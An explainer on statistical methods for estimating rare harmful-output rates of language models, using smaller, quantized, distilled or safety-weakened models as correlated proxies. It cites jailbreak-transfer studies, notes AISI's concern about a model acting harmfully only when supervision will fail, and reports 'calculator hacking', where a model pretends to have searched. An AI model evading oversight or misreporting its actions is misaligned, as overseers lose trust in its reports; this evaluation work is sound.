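# Estimating the probability of rare harmful model outputs with cheap correlated models

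## What is being estimated and why plain sampling runs out

At each step, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software samples one according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies on different runs, and a model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply on the next attempt. Rare-event estimation aims to measure how often such failures happen. The simplest method is to run the model many times and count them. This works well for failures that occur once in a hundred runs, but it requires too many runs to be practical for failures that occur once in a million. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need fewer runs. One family of methods uses a second model that takes less compute to run or fails more often, and whose failures resemble those of the model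 under test.

The *target model* is the model whose rate of harmful outputs we want to estimate. A *judge*, usually another language model, classifies each output as harmful or not, and a *failure* is an output that the judge classifies as harmful. A *cheap model* is any model that costs less to run or fails more often than the target model and helps estimate the target model's failure rate.

### One prompt, many prompts, the worst prompt

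From run to run, users send different prompts, and the target model answers the same prompt differently. Let x be a prompt from some stated distribution D, such as a month of chat traffic or a list of dangerous requests. The *prompt-level failure probability* q(x) is the probability that the target model fails on x, over its own random sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query-risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability.

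The *failure rate* p is the average of q(x) over the distribution:

p = E[q(x)], with x from D.

Multiplying p by the number of requests gives the expected number of failures. If n users each send one prompt from D, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output. That averages one harmful output a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

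The risk of the worst prompt among n is the maximum of q(x₁), …, q(xₙ). This maximum matters when people can copy and reuse a bad prompt, as they do with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). If F(τ) is the share of prompts with q(x) at or below a threshold τ, the chance that the maximum exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Calculating this chance requires knowing the whole upper tail of q, not just its average.

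Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference. Model A always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. Model B fails on every prompt with probability one in 10,000. Both have p = 0.0001, so both produce the same expected number of failures over a large deployment. But among 100,000 prompts, the worst one for model A almost certainly fails every time, while the worst one for model B still fails with probability one in 10,000. A developer could fix A by blocking the prompts that fail. Blocking prompts would not help with B, because an attacker could resample any remaining prompt until it failed.

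A fourth quantity, "behavior frequency", is easy to mistake for p. Jones and colleagues define it as the share of prompts whose q(x) exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 1%, model A's behavior frequency is one in 10,000 and model B's is zero.

How much of the randomness comes from the prompts and how much from the sampling also decides how to spend a testing budget. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a benchmark score with the law of total variance. For failures, the split is

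p(1 − p) = Var[q(x)] + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))].

The first term on the right is the variance between prompts, and the second is the variance from the model's sampling. A tester who runs m prompts k times each gets an estimate of p with variance Var[q(x)]/m + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))]/(mk). Repeating a prompt adds no information for model A, whose sampling term is zero, but is as useful as adding a new prompt for model B, whose prompt term is zero. If new prompts are freely available, running mk different prompts once each never gives a higher variance than running m prompts k times each.

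Wang found that sampling noise usually exceeds prompt noise when two models are evaluated on the same benchmark, but those benchmarks measure accuracy on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and rare failures may well behave differently. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful query can greatly change the estimated probability of failure. They had the model Grok-3 write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries. For one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated failure probability of Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. If all 26 wordings were equally common, the worst one alone would put the average above 1%. Estimating q very precisely for one wording would therefore give almost no information about p.

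Published methods often treat only one of the two sources of randomness. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, run their models at temperature 0, so the model always outputs its most probable token. Then q(x) is either 0 or 1, and p is the share of prompts that fail. In their main experiments, Angell and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and estimate q(x) over the sampling. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, divide earlier work in much the same way. A claimed saving in runs for q(x) does not necessarily apply to p, because estimating p also requires finding the prompts on which q(x) is large.

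### The cost of counting

*Plain sampling*, or naive Monte Carlo, estimates p as the number of failures divided by the number of runs. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, work out its cost for engineers who need the failure probability of a bridge or an aircraft, and the algebra is the same here. Each run yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a single run has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent runs has mean p and variance

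p(1 − p)/n.

What matters for a rare event is the *relative error*, the standard error divided by the true probability. An uncertainty of 0.001 is small if p is 0.3 and useless if p is 0.00001. Taking the square root of the variance and dividing by p gives

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) for small p.

The expected number of failures in n runs is np, so the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p runs. Even a relative error of 50% requires four failures, or 4/p runs.

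| True failure rate | Runs for 10% relative error | Runs for 50% relative error | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 4 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 billion | 4 billion | 3 billion |

At 500 tokens a reply, the hundred million runs needed to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure would produce fifty billion tokens, all of which the judge would have to read. For a model that works for an hour on each task, that many runs would be prohibitively expensive.

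The main advantage of plain sampling, which Beck and Zuev stress, is that its accuracy does not depend on the dimension of the problem or on the shape of the region where failures lie. The tester needs no theory of which prompts are dangerous. Most methods that use less compute rely on such a theory, and they can give inaccurate estimates where that theory is wrong.

Often none of the n runs fails, but the test still gives an upper bound on the failure rate p. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives as the exact one-sided limit for early clinical trials. This limit is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug regulators rely on this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has had a particular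 side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

If ten thousand runs produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below 3 in 10,000. For a service with a million requests a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day. The bound also falls slowly, since halving it takes twice as many clean runs. It is also only an upper bound. As Wu and Hilton point out, when p is far below 1/n, n runs almost always produce zero failures, so the count can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

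The bound requires independent runs and applies only to the distribution they were drawn from. For example, ten thousand clean runs on one prompt bound q only for that prompt, and the same number on last year's traffic bound the rate only for that traffic.

### Do rates this small matter?

Language models handle billions of requests a day, so a failure rate of one in a billion would still mean a few failures every day. Angell and colleagues used brute-force sampling to investigate whether safety-trained models have failures in this range at all. They used the 313 harmful queries in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model ought to refuse, without adding jailbreaks. They put each query to five safety-tuned open models 10,000 times at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The StrongREJECT judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted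 scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they also generated one "greedy" answer to each query by choosing the most probable token at every step.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

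Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged on a single greedy answer, but after 10,000 samples they are ten points apart. The usual one-answer test therefore misses most of the queries on which these models can fail, and can lead us to misjudge which of two models is safer.

The 74.0% in the right-hand column is the share of queries with at least one hit in 10,000 samples, not the share of replies that fail. A query with a failure probability of just one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one harmless reply in 10,000, most harmless queries would be counted too. The models are also small, and the prompts are open requests for harmful help, so none of these percentages applies to ordinary traffic on a frontier model. Even 10,000 samples give only a rough estimate of q for a single prompt. If ten of them are failures, the 95%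 interval for q is about 5 to 18 in 10,000.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The best public evidence for ordinary traffic comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad replies was the forecast of the failure rate after release. This method estimates p by plain sampling, with real traffic as the prompt distribution. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026.

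Most of the rates were high enough to estimate with that many runs. In GPT-5.4's production traffic, rates for the nine categories of disallowed content ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 replies (self-harm) to 110.2 per 100,000 (sexual content). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

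The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. More runs would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error, and a cheap model would not have corrected it either.

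OpenAI says it does not expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This is consistent with the formula above, which gives a relative error of 45% at that rate, since a million conversations would contain about five failures. Misbehavior that nobody has listed in advance must be more common to be detected. Williams and colleagues assume that they will notice any new type that appears at least ten times in their audit, and they accept a 5% overall chance of missing any of up to ten such types. With about 700,000 production conversations, each type must then occur at a rate of at least 2.86 per 100,000, or one in 35,000, because ten appearances are nearly certain only when a type appears twenty times on average.

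Both accounts mention a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none, and an estimate with a 10% relative error would take a billion. A service with a billion conversations a day would see a hundred such failures daily. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could skew the sample toward conversations where misbehavior is more likely and then correct for the skew. That requires knowing in advance which conversations those are, and a model that takes little compute to run might help identify them.

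### What a cheap model could contribute

Suppose a smaller sibling of the target model answers the same prompts. Two numbers describe how well its failures match. *Recall* is the share of the target model's failures that the cheap model also shows or flags. *Precision* is the share of the cheap model's failures or flags on which the target model also fails. Both have the overlap as their numerator, so they are tied together:

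p × recall = (cheap model's failure rate) × precision.

If a target model fails on one prompt in 10,000 and a cheap model fails on one in 100 with a recall of 80%, the cheap model's precision is 0.8%. Even this low precision is useful, because the target model fails eighty times as often on prompts where the cheap model fails as it does on the full distribution. About 1.25 million runs of the cheap model would find 12,500 such prompts, and running the target model on them would produce about a hundred failures. Plain sampling needs a million runs of the target model to produce the same number.

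The other 20% of the target model's failures are scattered over the 99% of prompts that the cheap model handles safely, at a rate of about one in 50,000. Finding them is a harder version of the original problem. A tester who skips them gets a lower bound on p, and the size of the shortfall depends entirely on recall. Recall takes more runs to measure than precision, because it requires a collection of the target model's own failures, while precision requires only prompts on which the cheap model fails, which are plentiful. In this example, finding thirty of the target model's failures would take 300,000 runs.

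A cheap model can help in several ways, each with different requirements. A tester can run both models on the same prompts, measure the average difference between their results, and add it to the cheap model's own failure rate, estimated precisely from many more runs. The cheap model's result then acts as a *control variate*, a correlated quantity with a known mean, used to cancel noise. This helps only if the difference is less noisy than the target model's failures alone. A *multilevel estimator* extends the idea to a chain of successively better models. The tester can also use the cheap model to choose which prompts to run on the target model, as in the example, which requires the cheap model to have high recall.

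A tester can also sample outputs from a failure-prone model and reweight each one by how much more or less likely the target model was to write it. Angell and colleagues do this with a copy of the target model that they steer toward compliance. The tester must be able to compute the probability that the target model gives to a text. Finally, a tester can measure failures in weaker models or under harsher conditions, where they are common, fit a trend, and extend it to the target model. This method takes the fewest runs but relies most heavily on an assumption, which is that the trend continues.

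### How the Alignment Project poses the problem

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds work on this question through its Alignment Project. The project's fund has over £15 million from governments, companies, venture capital and philanthropy, according to the forum version of *Probabilistic Methods*, part of its research agenda. The version on AISI's own site uses Wu and Hilton's formulation of the problem, which is to estimate the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property, given a formally specified input distribution, "even when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling".

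Besides the volume of traffic, AISI is concerned that an AI system intending to subvert human supervision might act harmfully only in the rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. A small benchmark would almost never contain such a case. This setting is harder than the one assumed in the arithmetic above, because the dangerous prompts may have close to zero probability under any distribution a tester would think to write down. If so, even a correct estimate of p gives little assurance of safety.

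The page lists two example subproblems. One is to find new methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which uses transformers of one, two and four layers and output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton obtained the true values from about four billion runs per input distribution but allowed each method only 65,536 runs. The other subproblem, "eliciting bad contexts", is to find out whether a model contains enough information to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously.

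Control variates, multilevel estimators and the use of a model that takes less compute to run don't appear on the page. The subproblems are only examples, so the omission doesn't mean that AISI has ruled such methods out. AISI has funded related work. Angell and colleagues acknowledge an Alignment Project grant for evaluating "safe" models using what the grant's title calls "unsafe alter egos".

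## Choosing a cheap model and measuring shared failures

A cheap model is useful only if it fails on many of the same prompts as the target model. There are six main candidates.

| Cheap model | Cost per run | What it shares with the target model | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling from the same developer | Roughly proportional to its size | Usually much of the training data and the safety methods | Anyone, if the developer releases or sells it |
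| Distilled student (a model trained on the target model's replies) | Roughly proportional to its size, after the cost of training it | The target model's way of answering | Anyone who can collect enough replies and train a model |
| Quantized copy (weights rounded to fewer bits) | Somewhat lower; a 4-bit copy is about a quarter of the size | Everything except the rounding error | Anyone with the weights |
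| Earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training) | The same | All training up to that point | The developer, or anyone if published |
| Copy with weakened safety training | The same | Nearly everything else | The developer, or anyone with the weights |
| Classifier that reads only the prompt | Close to zero | Nothing, unless the tester trains it on the target model's labeled replies | Anyone |

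Outsiders who test a closed model have neither its weights nor its checkpoints, so they are limited to a smaller sibling if the developer sells one, a student they train themselves, and a prompt classifier. Developers can use all six options. Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that labs usually already have less safety-trained variants of a model, and that failures that are rare in the model are common in those variants.

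### Ordinary agreement and shared failures

Two models that each fail on one prompt in 10,000, and never on the same prompt, still agree on 99.98% of prompts, so high overall agreement is almost no evidence of high recall.

Agreement also tends to be lower on failures than elsewhere. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models with their quantized copies on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy usually moved by less than 1%, but many individual answers changed. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. For Yi-34B the figures were 6.0% and 19.4%. Some wrong answers changed to other wrong answers, so fewer errors disappeared than these figures suggest. Wrong answers change more often because models tend to be less sure of them. The gap in probability between the top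 two options is smaller, so a slight disturbance can reverse their order.

Studies of correlated errors do not necessarily measure recall either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. This shows that models make similar mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same company. But the 60% figure covers only cases where both models are wrong, and recall depends on how often that happens.

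Two failure rates and a correlation do determine the overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard identity

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller rate. With rates of 10% and 5%, it is 0.5% if failures are independent and 5% if every failure of the better model is shared. For rare failures the range is much wider. If the target model fails on one prompt in 10,000 and the cheap model on one in 100, independence gives a recall of 1%, and complete overlap gives 100%. The correlation only rises from 0 to 0.10 between those extremes, because it is roughly the square root of recall times precision. A correlation that looks negligible can therefore accompany perfect recall.

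### Copies made from the target model's weights

The most detailed evidence on which models fail on the same prompts comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 one-billion-parameter models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 datasets. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, but with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

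| What two models share | Correlation of prompt-level failure rates | Chance that a prompt breaking one at least 90% of the time does the same to the other |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The correlations are corrected for the noise from having only 20 replies per prompt, but the percentages on the right are not. Training again on the same data gives a model that fails on noticeably different prompts, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. The gap between models that share a run and models that share only the data also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters.

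This favors cheap models made from the target model's own weights. A separately pretrained sibling resembles the second row at best, and it also differs in size. But the 0.984 applies to models with identical safety data, and a copy of the target model with weakened safety training might share less with it. An earlier checkpoint is also a less certain choice. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one pretraining run refused differently after identical safety training, although only the last 1% of their pretraining text differed.

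Failures in this experiment were also common. The judge put the average failure rate at 53%, but an audit of its labels lowered the estimate to 28%. The models agree partly because nearly all of them refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. None of these correlations describes failures that happen once in a million runs.

A quantized copy shares the original model's pretraining and safety training, but it can still disagree with the original on many prompts. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one setting, each model received 562 harmful requests and had to continue from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each. In the other, it answered 400 jailbreak prompts freely. Recall and precision can be calculated from the reported rates and the number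 of labels that changed.

| Copy and setting | Failures of the original | Failures of the copy | Shared | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit, compliant start | 101 | 105 | 76 | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit, compliant start | 101 | 136 | 68 | 67% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit, jailbreaks | 180 | 139 | 126 | 70% | 91% |

The 8-bit copy assigned almost exactly the same probabilities to reference text as the original, and its overall failure rate was within a point of the original's, but it missed a quarter of the original's failures. Kaya, who used greedy decoding, attributes the changes to replies near the boundary between complying and refusing, where a tiny disturbance can alter an early token and everything after it. At 4 bits, quantization made Qwen2.5-3B less safe in the first setting and Llama-3.2-3B safer in the second. Other 4-bit formats had different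 effects on the same models, so a tester has to check each copy separately. General quality checks aren't enough, as *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) also warns.

The results for quantized copies are compatible with the 0.984 correlation, because one study compares single replies and the other compares failure rates over many replies. Let c(x) be the probability that the cheap model fails on prompt x. If the two models sample independently, recall for single runs is

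recall = E[q(x)c(x)] / E[q(x)].

An exact duplicate of the target model has a recall of E[q(x)²]/E[q(x)]. This is 100% for model A in the previous section, whose failures all come from a few prompts, but 0.01% for model B, whose failures are spread evenly over all prompts. Even an exact duplicate can't make model B's failures easier to find, because every prompt is equally likely to produce one.

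### Smaller siblings and distilled students

Of the models that write full replies, smaller siblings save the most compute. They may also share failures, since *CritICL* (2026) hypothesizes that reasoning errors persist across sizes partly because siblings share a tokenizer, pretraining pipeline and instruction tuning. But belonging to the same family may matter less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, errors had a correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs within a family. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs within a family.

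In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 harmful prompts ten times each on 20 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, which gave 380 pairs of models. For each pair, they measured transfer as how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once on the other. They also measured how similarly the two models represented harmless prompts internally. Transfer was never weak between models with very similar representations, but it varied widely between less similar ones. A tester could use the similarity measure to choose among several sibling models before generating any harmful output, but doing so requires access to the internal activations of both models being compared.

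Distillation can increase the overlap between two models' failures. In three experiments, Angell, Brinkmann and He trained a student model from another model family on the target model's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts and on the student's own refusals of harmful ones. After this training, prompts that jailbroke the student were more likely to jailbreak the target model too. An outsider could do this through a paid API without requesting anything harmful. Distilling between models in the same family barely changed their similarity, possibly because it was already high.

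Students also tend to lose safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this across model families, even when the training tasks are harmless. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, failed on 3.1% of prompts, and training on its replies raised Gemma-2-2B's failure rate from 5.0% to 19.7%. A higher failure rate is no drawback in a cheap model if the additional failures include the target model's, but comparing the two models' failure rates can't show whether they do.

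High failure rates can make two models' failures overlap heavily by chance. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that a student model gave unsafe replies to 43 of 50 harmful medical prompts and its teacher to 33. Both must have failed on at least 26 of the same prompts, so recall, the share of the teacher's failures that the student also had, is at least about 79%. But a student that failed on 43 prompts at random would have an expected recall of 86%, so a recall above 80% would not by itself be evidence that the student inherited its teacher's weaknesses.

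### Classifiers that read only the prompt

A prompt classifier takes very little compute to run, so a tester can apply it to millions of prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), four fine-tuned classifiers predicted harmful exchanges from the prompt alone with a precision of 46% to 49%. Their precision and F1 scores imply a recall of about 60%. Across all exchanges, 3.6% were harmful, so the flagged ones were about thirteen times as likely to be harmful as the average. These classifiers were trained on prompts together with replies, and they might have done better if trained on prompts alone.

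Developers can also train a small classifier, or probe, on the target model's internal activations as it processes the prompt. To use the probe, developers run the target model on the prompt but don't need it to generate a reply. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that such probes can predict refusals and successful jailbreaks with high precision, but that they are less accurate for longer outputs. Neither kind of classifier can predict which of many runs on the same prompt will fail.

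### Why overlap may break down for rare failures

Some failures require abilities that a small model lacks, such as writing working malware or recognizing when supervision will fail. AISI is concerned with models that behave badly only when they recognize that supervision will fail. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model gave unsafe replies to 6.2% of prompts and the 27-billion-parameter model to 14.5%, so the smaller model's recall of the larger one's failures can't exceed 43%. In one example, the small model refused to explain how to manipulate a colleague, while the large one gave a strong disclaimer and then detailed instructions.

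Weaker models also fail in many ways that the target model does not. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) cites a study in which a model with 1.6 billion parameters was about four times as easy to attack with direct requests as its 12-billion-parameter sibling. Most of the additional failures would be false alarms for a tester interested in the larger model. In robotics, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that failures in a simulator often do not carry over to the real system, and uses a limited number of paired tests to correct for this. Which model fails more often can also depend on the type of failure. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a comparison of Qwen2.5-VL models in which reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% at 7 billion parameters to 4.7% at 72 billion, while sycophancy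 about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

Overlap can also shrink simply because failures are rarer. Suppose each prompt has a danger score for each model, the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, and each model fails on its highest-scoring prompts. If both models fail on 10% of prompts, recall is 56%. If both fail on one in 10,000, recall is only 19%. A pilot on common failures would therefore greatly overstate recall for rare ones. Choosing a cheap model that fails more often raises recall. If it fails on 1% of prompts and the target model still fails on one in 10,000, recall is 91% and precision is 0.9%.

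Real models may share more of the extreme cases than the normal distribution implies. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all the models failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A normal distribution fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on 2.1%. Chen also proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. A tester who combines several cheap models therefore has to measure directly how often they all miss the same failure of the target model.

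### Measuring overlap in a pilot

The pilot tests risky prompts more heavily to collect enough of the target model's failures to measure recall, then corrects for this oversampling.

1. Draw a large pool of prompts from the distribution of interest and divide it into groups by estimated risk, using a prompt classifier or some other score that does not depend on the cheap model. If the cheap model chose the prompts, the pilot would leave out the failures that it misses, and recall would look too high.
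2. Sample heavily from the risky groups and lightly from the others. Give each prompt a weight equal to the number of prompts in its group divided by the number sampled from it.
3. Run the target model and the cheap model on every sampled prompt with the same judge. Where possible, run the target model a second time, which shows how often it repeats its own failures.
4. Have people check the labels without knowing which model wrote which reply.
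5. Calculate weighted recall and precision, with intervals.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains, for online comments, that a poor classifier makes this kind of grouping less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) covers a related approach for image categories so rare that a random sample would contain few examples. Testers can't weight prompts that a red team wrote by hand, because the probability of those prompts under the original distribution is unknown. Recall measured on them therefore applies only to that collection.

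Kaya's labeling design suits step 4. Humans labeled every pair of replies to which the judge had given different labels, plus 25 random pairs from each of the two groups where the judge's labels agreed, with weights to restore the original proportions. Checking the pairs that agreed was important. The judge labeled 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while the rate based on the weighted human labels was 38%.

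Let Tᵢ be 1 if the target model failed on prompt i and 0 otherwise, let Cᵢ be the same for the cheap model, and let wᵢ be the weight. The estimates are

recall = Σ wᵢTᵢCᵢ / Σ wᵢTᵢ

precision = Σ wᵢTᵢCᵢ / Σ wᵢCᵢ.

Suppose the pilot finds 20 equally weighted failures of the target model, and the cheap model shares 16 of them. Recall is then 80%, with an exact 95% interval of 56% to 94%. A tester who counts only the failures that the cheap model flags would have to multiply that count by 1.25 to account for the rest, but the right factor could be anywhere from 1.06 to 1.78. If the cheap model shared 80 of 100 failures, recall would still be 80%, but the interval would narrow to 71% to 87%.

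Unequal weights can change recall substantially. Suppose 18 of the 20 failures come from a risky group with a weight of 1, and the cheap model shares 16 of them. The other two come from a low-risk group with a weight of 20, and the cheap model shares neither. Weighted recall is 16/(18 + 40), or 28%. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted failures that would carry as much information, is (Σw)²/Σw², or about four. The exact binomial interval no longer applies. One alternative is to resample prompts within each group repeatedly and recalculate recall each time, but this is unreliable with so few failures. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes intervals based on a beta-binomial distribution for the number of positives in each group, and notes that some simpler intervals shrink to a single point when estimated recall is 0% or 100%.

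When precision is low, a separate sample is needed to estimate it. If the true precision is 0.8%, running the target model on 1,000 prompts where the cheap model fails would produce about eight failures, and the interval for precision would run from about 0.3% to 1.6%.

The low-risk group is the hardest part of the pilot. If it makes up 99% of traffic and the target model has no failures in 3,000 runs on it, then by the rule of three the failure rate there could still be as high as one in 1,000. For a model that fails once in 10,000 runs overall, that limit is ten times the overall rate, so most of its failures could be in the group where the pilot found none. Unless the tester does many more runs on that group, the pilot measures recall only for the risky prompts.

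## Control variates, or subtracting the cheap model's result

A batch of test prompts can by chance contain more dangerous prompts than usual, which makes the target model's failure count too high. A cheap model that shares many of the target model's failures will probably also fail more often than usual on that batch. A tester who knows the cheap model's long-run failure rate can measure this excess and subtract part of it from the target model's count. The cheap model's result is the control variate. The target model still runs on randomly drawn prompts, as in plain sampling, so a poorly correlated cheap model wastes compute but doesn't bias the estimate.

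### The estimator

Draw n prompts from the distribution D and run both models once on each. As before, Tᵢ and Cᵢ are 1 or 0 depending on whether the target model and the cheap model fail on prompt i. Write T̄ and C̄ for the two averages and r for the cheap model's failure rate, and assume for now that the tester knows r exactly. The estimate of p is

p̂ = T̄ − β(C̄ − r),

where β is a coefficient that the tester chooses. Since C̄ equals r on average, the term in brackets is zero on average, and p̂ is unbiased for any fixed β.

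Suppose the cheap model fails once in 10,000 runs, so a tester expects it to fail ten times on 100,000 prompts. On one such batch it fails 14 times, and the target model fails 13 times. With β = 0.8, the corrected count for the target model is 13 − 0.8 × (14 − 10) = 9.8.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(p̂) = [Var(T) − 2β Cov(T, C) + β² Var(C)]/n.

This is a quadratic in β, with its minimum at

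β* = Cov(T, C)/Var(C).

Putting β* back into the variance gives

Var(p̂) = (1 − ρ²) Var(T)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' failures. The first factor is the whole benefit. For a given accuracy, the number of target runs falls by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the runs, halving them takes a correlation of 0.71, and a tenfold saving takes 0.95.

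Several fields use this estimator under other names. Engineers pair a compute-intensive simulation with a simplified one and call this multifidelity estimation, which Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018) review in *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization*. Statisticians combine a few human labels with many machine predictions and call this prediction-powered inference. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show that for averages this is a control variate. They also show that survey statisticians already had both versions, the "difference estimator", which fixes β at 1, and the generalized regression estimator, which tunes β to the data. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) points out that the best coefficient is also the same.

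Results from these fields therefore carry over to language models, including a limit on what any refinement can achieve. Chen, Guo and Li (2026) explain in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that when both models give yes-or-no results, 1 − ρ² is the best factor any asymptotically unbiased estimator can reach with the same data. A tester can do better only by changing which prompts the target model runs on or by getting more than a yes or no from the cheap model.

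### Recall times precision

For rare failures the correlation is roughly the square root of recall times precision, as noted earlier, and the derivation is short. Var(T) is p(1 − p), which is almost exactly p, and Var(C) is almost exactly r. The covariance is close to the probability that both models fail, which is p × recall. So

ρ² ≈ (p × recall)²/(p × r) = recall × (p × recall/r) = recall × precision.

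Iyanda and Arief (2026) prove this limit in *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations*, provided that precision doesn't shrink toward zero as failures get rarer. By the same approximation, the best coefficient β* is close to the cheap model's precision. This makes sense because precision is the number of target failures that go with each extra failure of the cheap model.

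Reducing the variance tenfold requires the product of recall and precision to be 0.9, for example 95% each. This product also equals recall² × p/r, where p and r are the failure rates of the target model and the cheap model. A cheap model that fails ten times as often as the target model can therefore remove at most a tenth of the variance, even if it shares all of the target model's failures.

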